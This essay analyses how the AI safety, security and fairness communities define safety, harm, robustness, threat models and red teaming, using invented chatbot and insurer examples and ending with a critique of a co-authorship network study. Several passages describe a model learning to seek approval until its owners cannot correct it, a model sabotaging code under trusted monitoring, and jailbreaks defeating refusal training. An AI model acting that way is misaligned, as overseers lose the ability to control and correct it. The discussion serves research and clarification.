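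Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses advisers purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The first should do best, since it never has to reject a good project for being the wrong kind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophes would then get less attention by saying that work on them would still rank first if it deserved to, though they suspect it would not. They want the two kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

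On a narrow definition of the kind Yudkowsky prefers, by contrast, AI safety is research that aims to prevent catastrophes. This definition withstands the argument from explanation better than Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow, because it can include experiments on today's models if their purpose is to prevent catastrophes, just as cancer research includes a great deal of work on healthy cells. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this reply. They say such experiments count only if one also assumes that lessons from present systems carry over to future ones, and that only people who already accept the narrow view will bother to defend that assumption in their papers. This is a fair complaint about gatekeeping, but anyone who hopes to prevent a future harm by studying a present model needs the same assumption, whatever the field is called.

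Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument has a bigger gap, because they stipulate that people in the unrestricted community rank projects by the harm they would prevent, whereas a real committee has to estimate this. They themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. If all projects were ranked together, work on harms that have never happened could lose out because the evidence is thin, even if the harms would be enormous. There is also a political drawback. One person at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that putting content moderation under the same heading as bioweapons would make the whole subject look partisan.

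The broad definition also doesn't cover everything that fairness researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that it mostly excludes questions about who holds power legitimately, and about justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. A fairness researcher who asks who got to decide would have to rephrase the question in terms of harm for the definition to cover it.

These papers make a good case that work on bias and work on catastrophe share causes and methods, and that researchers in each area should read the other's work. They do not show that putting both under one label would send money to better projects. Showing this would require comparing the harm of a biased loan decision with that of a small chance of disaster, and the three communities measure harm in different units.

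### Three ways to count harm

In security, harm usually means a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might copy a secret model, plant false records in its training data, or flood a service with requests until customers can't use it. Researchers count breaches, or the weaknesses that make them possible. One working attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, though it doesn't show how many people would suffer from it.

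Engineers and many safety researchers think of harm as an event with a severity and a probability. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply severity by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people equals ten expected deaths a year. But in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies, so a count of past deaths would almost certainly miss the risk, and for human extinction there can be no past cases. The evidence has to come from tests, near misses and reasoning about how the accident could happen.

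Khlaaf applies the same procedure to bias, treating a language model whose output disproportionately harms some groups as a hazard. In an informal example, Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity, with a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings measure how severe the harm is and how often it occurs, but not how unequally it is distributed across groups.

That inequality is what fairness researchers mostly count. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that follow from a system's use in the world. From 172 articles and frameworks they drew up five types:

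- Representational harms demean, stereotype or erase a group, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms deprive people of opportunities or resources, such as a job, a mortgage or a kidney transplant.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, as speech recognition often does.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, for example when software makes it easier to stalk someone.
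- Social system harms affect society at large, and include disinformation and damage to the environment.

The scheme is still a standard one. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms, adopts it as "prominent and highly cited". But *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds no consensus on a comprehensive list of harms, and argues that anyone who measures them must also justify a threshold at which a difference stops being trivial.

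In fairness research, harm is a gap between groups, and the evidence for it is a comparison. A single case isn't enough, because a person who gets a poor answer can't tell whether someone else would have got a better one. But a gap in a model's output doesn't by itself show what users experience. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorted 791 measures from 257 papers by the five types of harm. Only about 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for judging the result, and 6.7 per cent concerned quality of service. It found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced.

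The OECD's definitions are an attempt at something that many countries could use. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
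- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard. The definition includes "series of events" partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. Each community can find its subject somewhere on the list of harms. A stolen model, for example, is harm to property. Unequal service has no entry of its own, so it has to be counted under another, such as damage to health or a breach of rights, and what counts as a breach varies from country to country.

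### A chatbot that gives worse advice in one dialect

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers 10 per cent of medical questions wrongly, but 13 per cent when patients write in a particular dialect. Nobody has tampered with it. Speakers of the dialect ask it 100,000 questions a year, so they get about 3,000 more wrong answers a year than they would at the general rate.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six programs that search a collection of documents, which is how many chatbots find material before they answer. They took 4,999 health questions that patients had put to doctors online, rewrote them with features of African American Language, and checked how high each program ranked the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. All six ranked it lower for the rewritten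 questions. The programs also did worse on questions that patients themselves had written with such features, although for one program that gap could have been chance. The rewriting introduced some noise, so the controlled test probably exaggerates the effect. The study tested only the search, not the advice a chatbot would then give.

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, came closer to testing the advice itself. They had 1,000 cases from medical exams retold in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one full of money worries and the other of family and tradition. Twelve open models chose among listed answers, and were wrong 36.5 per cent of the time for the clinician and 46.2 per cent for the patients. When one patient with dementia said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", most of the models still chose a disease known for hallucinations.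 The voices are not dialects, and the models were fairly small. The patients' versions also differed from the clinician's in ways other than voice, so Singh and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to voice.

Evidence on dialect itself comes from general exam questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy on one test fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when questions the models had answered correctly in standard English were reworded in Singaporean or African American English. Using only those questions inflates the drop, because the models would lose some lucky guesses under any rewording.

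A difference is not always a disadvantage, however. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same symptoms to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs, though it rated the symptoms about equally severe. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell to 6.7 per cent, so the model apparently infers where the patient lives from the language of the prompt. Whether the Japanese speaker is worse off depends on which advice is right, and the percentages don't show that. In the hospital example, the advice is assumed to be wrong.

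The hospital's 3,000 extra wrong answers come out differently in each unit. Someone who counts breaches or catastrophes finds none. A fairness audit finds one gap of three percentage points. A database of incidents might contain thousands of entries or, more likely, hardly any, because few patients would know that they had anything to report. The definitions also give different verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict on the chatbot |
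|---|---|
| Safety as freedom from intolerable risk | A safety failure if 13 per cent is more than the hospital tolerates, but easy to miss if it checks only the average |
| Safety as no harm to the system's surroundings (Khlaaf) | A hazard, even if the chatbot meets its specification |
| Safety as no unintended harm (Lin and colleagues) | A safety failure, since they count both bias and wrong medical advice as safety matters |
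| Safety as prevention of catastrophe | Not a safety failure |
| Safety as refusal of harmful requests | A pass, because nobody asked for anything forbidden |
| AI safety as all research on reducing harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Work on closing the gap is AI safety research |
| Security as resistance to attack (Lin and colleagues) | Not a security failure, because nobody attacked |
| Harm as adverse lived experience (Shelby and colleagues) | A quality-of-service harm |
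| AI incident (Perset and Aranda) | An incident if someone's health suffers or the gap violates protected rights, and a hazard if either could plausibly happen |

Most of the disagreement over "safety" in this table is about what the word means. A researcher who reserves it for catastrophes and one who uses it for all unintended harm can agree on the gap's size and cause, and that it won't end civilisation. Fairness researchers have a small dispute of their own about labels, which doesn't change the facts about the patients. Tang and colleagues call their gap an allocational harm because it gives people unequal access to health information, but in Shelby and colleagues' scheme, uneven performance fits more naturally under quality of service.

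The security verdict is different because it depends on whether somebody caused the gap on purpose. If an intruder had planted bad examples in the training data, patients would get the same answers as if the gap were accidental. But the hospital would then need to find out what else the intruder had altered, and retraining the model on the same data would not help.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone avoided the words "safety" and "harm". If a patient gets a worse answer from the chatbot because of how she writes, but ignores it and comes to no medical harm, a fairness researcher may think the hospital has wronged her, while an engineer may see a near miss with no consequences. They may also disagree about whether 13 per cent is tolerable for patients like her when the figure for others is 10. These are disputes about values. How many patients act on the wrong advice and fall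 ill is a question of fact, but the hospital could answer it only by following the patients, not by testing the chatbot again.

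## What "robustness" and "threat model" mean in each community

Roughly, a system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. Researchers can write this as a formula, so "robustness" looks easier to define than "safety" or "harm", but the communities and their funders differ over which changes count. The US National Science Foundation listed robustness among the qualities it wanted from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, created its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme to support such research. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites the two programmes as a sign that funders treat safety and security as separate goals.

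According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), different communities' understandings of robustness "overlap only a little". *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) attributes such differences mainly to what people want the word to capture, rather than to conflicting theories or experiments. If so, many arguments about robustness are disputes about what the word means. This also helps explain why most of the technical definitions have the same mathematical form, even though they look so different in use.

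### One formula, filled in three ways

The form is:

R = max over Q in U of E_Q[loss]

The loss measures how badly the model does on one case. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Q is a condition the system might meet, described by how often each kind of case comes up. E_Q[loss] is the average loss under Q, which in the simplest version is the error rate. U is the set of conditions the researcher has decided to allow for. R is the average loss under the worst condition in U, and the most robust model is the one with the lowest R.

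The idea comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many papers a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that would do best under the worst distribution of demand consistent with those two numbers.

In security, U contains every change an attacker can make to the input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives each input a set of allowed changes, which "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". For a photograph, the set might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The attacker picks the change that most increases the model's loss on each photograph, and the developer tries to keep the average loss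 low despite these changes.

Mądry and colleagues maximise the loss for each input and then take the average, while the general formula averages first and then takes the worst condition. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the two results are equal, under mild assumptions, if U contains every distribution that an attacker could produce by moving each input no further than the limit. They are equal because an attacker who makes each input as bad as possible also produces the worst distribution in U.

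Against the strongest attacks they tried, Mądry and colleagues got more than 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46 per cent on small photographs of objects. Such a result covers only the set of allowed changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that it gives a lower bound on the model's performance across them, including random noise of the same size. But many natural changes, such as fog, which can alter nearly every pixel in a photograph by a large amount, fall outside any set that attack researchers know how to define.

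Safety researchers fill U with unfamiliar environments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this problem distributional shift and gives the example of a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and might try to wash one with soap. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which is about machine learning in general, supplies the matching formula, the highest error over all environments, seen and unseen. Its example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The classifier does well on such photographs but fails on a cow on a beach, because it has learned to label green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels.

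In principle, their set includes environments that nobody will ever observe, such as one where the Sun is switched off, so R is impossible to measure directly. Developers could instead take the worst case over the environments they have data for, but Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to training on a weighted average of those environments, so the model can still rely on the grass.

In fairness research, U contains groups of people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) defines R as the expected loss of the worst-off group, and connects it to John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as it can. This harm can arise without an attacker or a new environment, because ordinary training minimises the average loss and a small group contributes little to that average.

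They also show how the harm can grow when people who get poor results stop using a system, because the next version learns from fewer of them and serves those who remain even worse. In one simulation, two groups started out equal in size and with similarly high accuracy, but chance fluctuations created an imbalance, and after 500 rounds of ordinary retraining one group had almost disappeared from the data. Training for the worst case prevented this. In a test with crowd workers using an autocomplete tool, it also raised median satisfaction among those typing tweets in African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5.

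When developers know which group each person belongs to, the formula is simple to compute. The error rate for any mixture of groups cannot be higher than the rate for the worst group, so they only have to compare the groups one by one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this on pictures of birds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted most waterbirds onto water and most landbirds onto land, so that only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network got 97.3 per cent of the test pictures right, but only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. Training for the worst group, with a strong penalty to stop the network from memorising its pictures, raised accuracy in that group to 84.6 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

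They used the same method on a classifier that judged whether people in photographs were blond. Few of the blond people in its training data were men. The method raised the classifier's accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 41.1 to 86.7 per cent. The mathematics is the same for the bird pictures, which pose the cow-on-a-beach problem, and the hair pictures, which pose a fairness problem.

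Researchers have used this overlap to carry methods from one field to another. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) lists uses of worst-case training against changed environments, attacks and unfairness, then combines the last two. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) matches particular kinds of changed data to particular problems in safety and fairness, so that a method for either can be used on the other. Yet it defines "AI security" as using AI to protect other systems from cyberthreats, whereas the security community mostly means protecting the AI. Fields can evidently share a formula without sharing a vocabulary. Robustness is also largely missing from the papers that join safety and ethics.

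### Three models and three winners

Suppose an insurer is choosing among three models for separating genuine claims from fraudulent ones. Nine in ten of its customers belong to group A and the rest to group B. The insurer measures each model's error rate on ordinary claims, on claims that fraudsters have altered to fool the model, and on claims from a region where the insurer has never worked. The numbers are invented.

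| Error rate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% of customers) | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Group B (10% of customers) | 13% | 15% | 5% |
| All ordinary claims | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Claims under attack | 45% | 20% | 50% |
| Claims from a new region | 9% | 14% | 11% |

The third row follows from the first two. For Model 1, 90 per cent of 3 plus 10 per cent of 13 makes 4.

A security researcher calls Model 2 the most robust, because attackers can fool it only 20 per cent of the time. A safety researcher who cares about unfamiliar conditions picks Model 1, which is wrong on 9 per cent of the claims from the new region. A fairness researcher picks Model 3, whose error rate for the worst-off group is 5 per cent. All three have applied the same formula correctly. If they cited the rows instead of using the word "robust", they would disagree only about which model the insurer should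 buy.

The formula can't settle that. If the insurer put all the conditions into one large U, Model 2 would win, because each model's worst figure is its figure under attack. The other rows would have no effect on the result, so even serving group B perfectly wouldn't improve a model's worst figure.

The insurer could also weight the conditions by how often they occur. If fraudsters alter fewer than about 7 per cent of claims, Model 1 makes fewer mistakes overall than Model 2. Above that share, Model 2 does better. A security researcher would object that the share depends on which model the insurer chooses, because more people will alter their claims once they learn that this fools Model 1 almost half the time. This factual dispute is hard to settle because the insurer would have to predict how people will respond to a model it hasn't yet installed.

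### What the formula leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that a model in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. The formula covers only the first requirement. Suppose Model 2 flagged most of its doubtful claims from the new region for a human to check, so that only 4 per cent of its claims there were wrong and unflagged. Suppose Model 1 got 9 per cent wrong and flagged none of them. Many safety researchers would then prefer Model 2, although its R is higher.

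The formula also gives a far-fetched condition as much weight as a likely one. Kuhn and colleagues report that focusing only on the worst case can make decisions too conservative. Sagawa and colleagues chose to work with known groups partly for this reason. Training over a very wide U produces models that are fitted to implausible conditions and do worse in likely ones, so someone has to decide which conditions U includes.

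The formula suits fairness researchers least, because many of them measure harm as a gap between groups and the formula takes no account of gaps. A model that was wrong on 14 per cent of claims from each group would have no gap, but it would rank below Model 1, which is wrong on 13 per cent of claims from its worst group. An overall figure for attacks also doesn't show whom the attacks affect. Model 2's 20 per cent under attack, for example, could combine 18 per cent for group A and 38 per cent for group B. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) proposes the term "robustness bias" for a model that withstands small changes to its input better for some groups than for others.

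Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. It finds the cases with the highest loss, which may not belong to the people who have suffered discrimination. They add that fairness is fundamentally a question about causes, which a method based on observed errors can only partly address.

Some established meanings of "robust" do not fit the formula. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines robustness as consistency between a model's results in training and in testing, however good or bad those results are. By this definition, a model that got half of all claims wrong in both training and testing would be perfectly robust.

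In statistics, "robustness" can mean nearly the opposite of what it means in fairness research. Classical robust methods give less weight to data points that fit badly, assuming they are probably errors. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many such methods correspond to the formula with the best condition in place of the worst. But the badly fitted points may represent customers from a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that false records planted by an adversary can look just like such a group, and leave open whether any method can both protect members of unknown groups and reject false records. A fix for one community's problem may therefore worsen another's.

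### Robustness in European law

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, so lawyers and engineers have to decide whether that means robustness to faults or to attacks. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds both in neighbouring paragraphs of Article 15. One ties robustness to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and the next covers attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its discussion of misuse, interprets robustness in the same article as a system's ability to work as intended while people deliberately try to get round its safeguards. It discusses robustness without an adversary separately. A compliance officer who read only one of these analyses could miss half of the requirement.

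The Act encourages benchmarks but, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), leaves open which ones are suitable and who should create and maintain them. Among existing benchmarks, RobustBench measures resistance to attacks, while WILDS measures how well models perform in new settings and when the mix of subgroups changes. In the insurer's case, Model 2 would score best on a benchmark like RobustBench, and Model 1 or Model 3 on one like WILDS.

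*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how safety engineers can deal with the ambiguity. Its method divides "lack of robustness" into malicious attacks and natural variation such as sensor noise, and requires evidence on each. For a component that detects tracks, one resulting goal is to argue that attacks are not relevant to this use. That may well be right, and writing the argument down is better than leaving it unstated. But the team that approves it must have expertise in safety, AI and the field of application, and the requirement does not mention security.

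### Who or what is the threat?

For a security researcher, the conditions in U follow from a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The insurer's threat model might describe a customer who wants a false claim paid, can alter that claim but not the training data, and has no copy of the model. Without a threat model, the 45 per cent in the table means little, since a fraudster who has studied a copy of Model 1 might fool it more often. Lin and colleagues describe the same situation from the defender's side as an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

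Safety researchers often use "threat model" for a causal story that ends in catastrophe. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind reviewed such stories in 2022 and treated a threat model as an account of both how people come to build very capable AI and how that AI leads to disaster. For example, a company might reward a model whenever human raters like its work. The model learns to seek approval rather than to do the work well, its owners give it more authority because it seems reliable, and by the time they notice the problem, they can no longer correct it. This story has no attacker; as Lin and colleagues put it, the "adversary" in safety is often complexity or uncertainty.

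A security engineer who asks for the threat model and gets this story will want to know who the attacker is and what access they have. A safety researcher who gets the insurer's statement about fraudsters may wonder how fraud could lead to a catastrophe. Both have been given a complete threat model, but it answers a different question from the one they were asking.

The two uses are most alike when safety researchers treat the AI system itself as the adversary. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage the code it wrote. They asked whether its developers could still use it safely with the help of a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human checking. Their threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, as a security engineer would expect. It is unusual only in that the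 defenders built the attacker and can inspect and retrain it.

Fairness researchers tend to look for the threat in the organisation that uses the system. Suppose the insurer learned that customers in group B rarely appeal and set its model to delay their claims. The model would work as the insurer intended, without outside interference. A security threat model written for the insurer would treat the insurer as the party to protect. The delays would not count as an accident either under the definition that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* takes from the 2016 paper, because that definition requires a result the designer did not expect.

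Security concepts can handle the case if someone writes the threat model for the customers instead. In 2020 Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed tools for people who are harmed by an organisation's systems and cannot count on the organisation to change them, such as residents of towns through which navigation apps send heavy traffic. The company would call the use of such tools an attack on its system, but the residents would be using them to defend themselves. On privacy, Qi and colleagues similarly note that AI service providers may themselves act as adversaries, since they can read their users' conversations. The obstacle is mostly practical, because the organisation that uses a system usually also commissions its threat model.

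### Accidents, attackers and averages

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety work had mostly assumed accidents and security work had mostly assumed attackers, and that people managing AI risks were overlooking one or the other. Accidents occur at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate them from past data and try to reduce the average. But attackers look for the weakest point, so a fault that would occur by accident one time in a million will occur every time if an attacker can trigger it at will.

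Qi and colleagues' main example was training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Companies collected many such requests and trained the model to turn them down, which reduces the average failure rate over a fixed list. Security researchers soon found ways around the refusals, because an attacker doesn't have to choose from the list. Qi and colleagues disagreed with people who concluded that the training was useless. They thought it did reduce accidental harm, and that the mistake was to expect it to stop attackers as well.

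The communities also disagreed about whether these "jailbreaks" mattered. Sceptics pointed out that when someone tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, the explanation was too naive to help. From a security point of view, the safeguard had failed, whatever the quality of the answer. Qi and colleagues favoured studying whether safeguards held, regardless of the quality of the answers, because they expected the answers to become more dangerous as models improved. Models have since become far more capable, which supports their reasoning.

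Qi and colleagues' contrast between averages and worst cases is too neat. Arjovsky and colleagues' formula for unfamiliar environments is for the worst case but doesn't assume an attacker, and a safety researcher who worries about extinction can hardly be content with a good average. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that estimates based on past data can miss rare disasters, and that attackers were becoming a larger part of safety work, particularly on existential risk. Their contrast describes what developers typically did in 2024 better than it describes what safety researchers wanted.

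They found an example of the neglect they complained of in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model, where they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of them about the security of AI. They also thought the confusion could spread to diplomacy, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security. One government might think an agreement on "AI safety" covers attacks while another thinks it doesn't.

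A year earlier, Khlaaf had suggested a tidier arrangement in which a safety assessment can often include the threat model, since a threat is one type of hazard. This is sound in principle, but the history of medical devices that Qi and colleagues recount suggests that the threat model is easily left out. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration still found it necessary to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022.

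Since then the boundary has moved but has not become much clearer. Lin and colleagues took up the argument in 2025, but their definitions depend on intent, which makes misuse hard to classify. In the same year the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Research on AI systems as possible saboteurs has also made worst-case reasoning about an intelligent opponent central to safety work, so a safety paper from 2026 is much more likely to consider an adversary than the contrast of 2024 would suggest.

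### Red teaming

"Red teaming" means staging an attack to find weaknesses, and how people do it depends on the threat they have in mind. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI, where it now covers both security flaws and harmful behaviour.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for keeping the security meaning. It presents AI red teaming as a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming, and calls for teams that examine a model together with the ordinary software around it and concentrate on the most serious vulnerabilities. Such a team tries to do what a particular opponent would do.

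AI companies more often use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model produce something harmful, whether or not anyone would have a motive to do so. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory, but that in practice its main goal seems to be a full view of a system's "harm surface". The companies may then use the examples they collect for training, and this is how a term for imitating an unpredictable opponent came to describe the fixed lists that Qi and colleagues criticised. In research on AI systems as saboteurs, the red team instead plays the part of the model.

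Fairness researchers also ask who is on the team. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that finding flaws that affect social groups unequally depends on who takes part, because people are more likely to notice failures that affect them. For the same reason, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes exercises open to the public. On this view, a team of only skilled attackers could be thorough by its own standards and still never write to the insurer's model the way a customer from group B would.

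The ambiguity also affects reported measurements. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that these rates can be compared only if they are defined against a stated threat model that includes probabilities. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 1 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others. Someone who tries 50 times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Two teams could therefore correctly report 1 per cent and 40 per cent for the same model if one assumed an attacker who tries once and the other assumed one who tries 50 times.

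Khlaaf warned that borrowing such terms without the rigour they imply can give people a false sense of assurance. *Security practices in AI development* discusses the harsher charge that red teaming can become "security theater" that companies invoke whenever anyone raises a concern. Both can happen without dishonesty. For example, an insurer that chose Model 3 after inviting customers from both groups to look for failures could truthfully tell its regulator that the model had been red teamed, even though fraudsters can fool it half the time.

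## What publication records show about the separation

Conference proceedings list each paper's authors, so they can help show whether safety and fairness researchers work separately. Roytburg and Miller used them to map who writes with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of papers and counted how many deal with the other field at all. Both studies call the wider field around fairness "ethics". Both find a separation, but some of their most striking figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

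### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were general ones on machine learning or language processing, and the others were FAccT, AIES and SaTML. They kept every paper that contained any of their safety or ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 hand-sorted papers, the keywords caught most of the relevant papers but also let through about half of the irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main subject was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

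A paper with keywords only from the safety list counts as pure safety, one with keywords only from the ethics list as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Fewer than 10 per cent of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. The same rule applied to authors, using the keywords from all their papers combined.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors, linking any two who had written a paper together. They excluded people with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent.

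That figure means little unless it is compared with what chance would produce. If two groups are equally large and people choose co-authors without regard to group, half of the links will still join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of null model, or randomised version of the network. In one, they kept every link in place and reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but redrew the links between them. They ran each about 1,000 times, and homophily in the real network was far above what the random versions produced. Given the proportions they report, about 51 per cent of links would join members of the same group by chance.

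### How much of the 83 per cent is built in

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right under their definitions, because if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them a mixed author. The two pure groups would therefore have no links between them, and homophily would be 100 per cent.

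Judging by the other figures, the mixed authors were probably put in one group or the other, presumably according to which kind of keyword they used more. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent join two safety researchers, and for ethics the figure is 68.2 per cent. So for every link between the groups there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, which means that 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group. This calculation works only if there are two groups and no third.

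Mixed authors are the largest group in the network, making up 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers, against 27 per cent for pure safety and 22 per cent for pure ethics. Half of these regular authors have used both vocabularies, which does not seem to fit the abstract's description of the field as "deeply insular".

But an author with ten safety papers counts as "mixed" if just one of them contains a single ethics keyword, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". Authors also specialise more than the 51 per cent suggests. If people with two papers had picked their subjects at random from this collection, about 59 per cent of them would have been mixed, and the share would have been higher among people with more papers.

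The measured homophily is also inflated because co-authors share their joint papers, and authors' labels come from their papers. If two researchers have two papers each, one of which they wrote together, the joint paper supplies roughly half of the keywords behind each person's label. The two are then likely to get the same label even if they chose each other without regard to field. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors, they removed this automatic resemblance along with any real preference, so their test can't distinguish the two. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

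Their second network largely avoids the problem. Each point is a paper, labelled from its own keywords, and a line joins two papers that share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2 per cent, against about 52 per cent by chance. Roytburg and Miller attribute the drop from 83.1 per cent to a few bridging authors who connect the literature, but removing the built-in resemblance would also lower the figure.

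The paper network is the better evidence, and it still shows a separation. People who have written about safety tend to write about safety again. But more than half of the links involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

Neither network shows whether the separation is unusual. Researchers mostly write with people in their own lab or department, on subjects they already know, so almost any two specialties in machine learning would show some homophily. Before calling the gap between safety and ethics a "schism", one would want to run the same calculation on an uncontroversial pair, such as computer vision and speech recognition. Roytburg and Miller did not make this comparison.

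### Distance and brokers

If A has written with B and B with C, a chain of co-authorship links A to C even if they have never written together. Roytburg and Miller found that chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors.

The gap between the two fields is real but modest, and it partly reflects a looser network within ethics research. Chains of up to five steps connect 23.6 per cent of safety pairs but only 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs, and an ethics researcher is slightly harder to reach from another ethics researcher than from a safety researcher. The ethics network may be looser because people in law, philosophy and the social sciences publish in smaller teams, and that looseness alone makes its members harder to reach from anywhere. At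 seven steps, the difference between pairs within and across the fields is no longer statistically significant.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between AI safety and ethics depends on a handful of people and would collapse without them. They ranked authors by their number of co-authors and found that the top 1 per cent lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. This claim matters most in practice because, if it is true, a funder who wants to keep the fields in touch should find and support those people.

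The null models undercut this conclusion.

| Share of shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Redrawn links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

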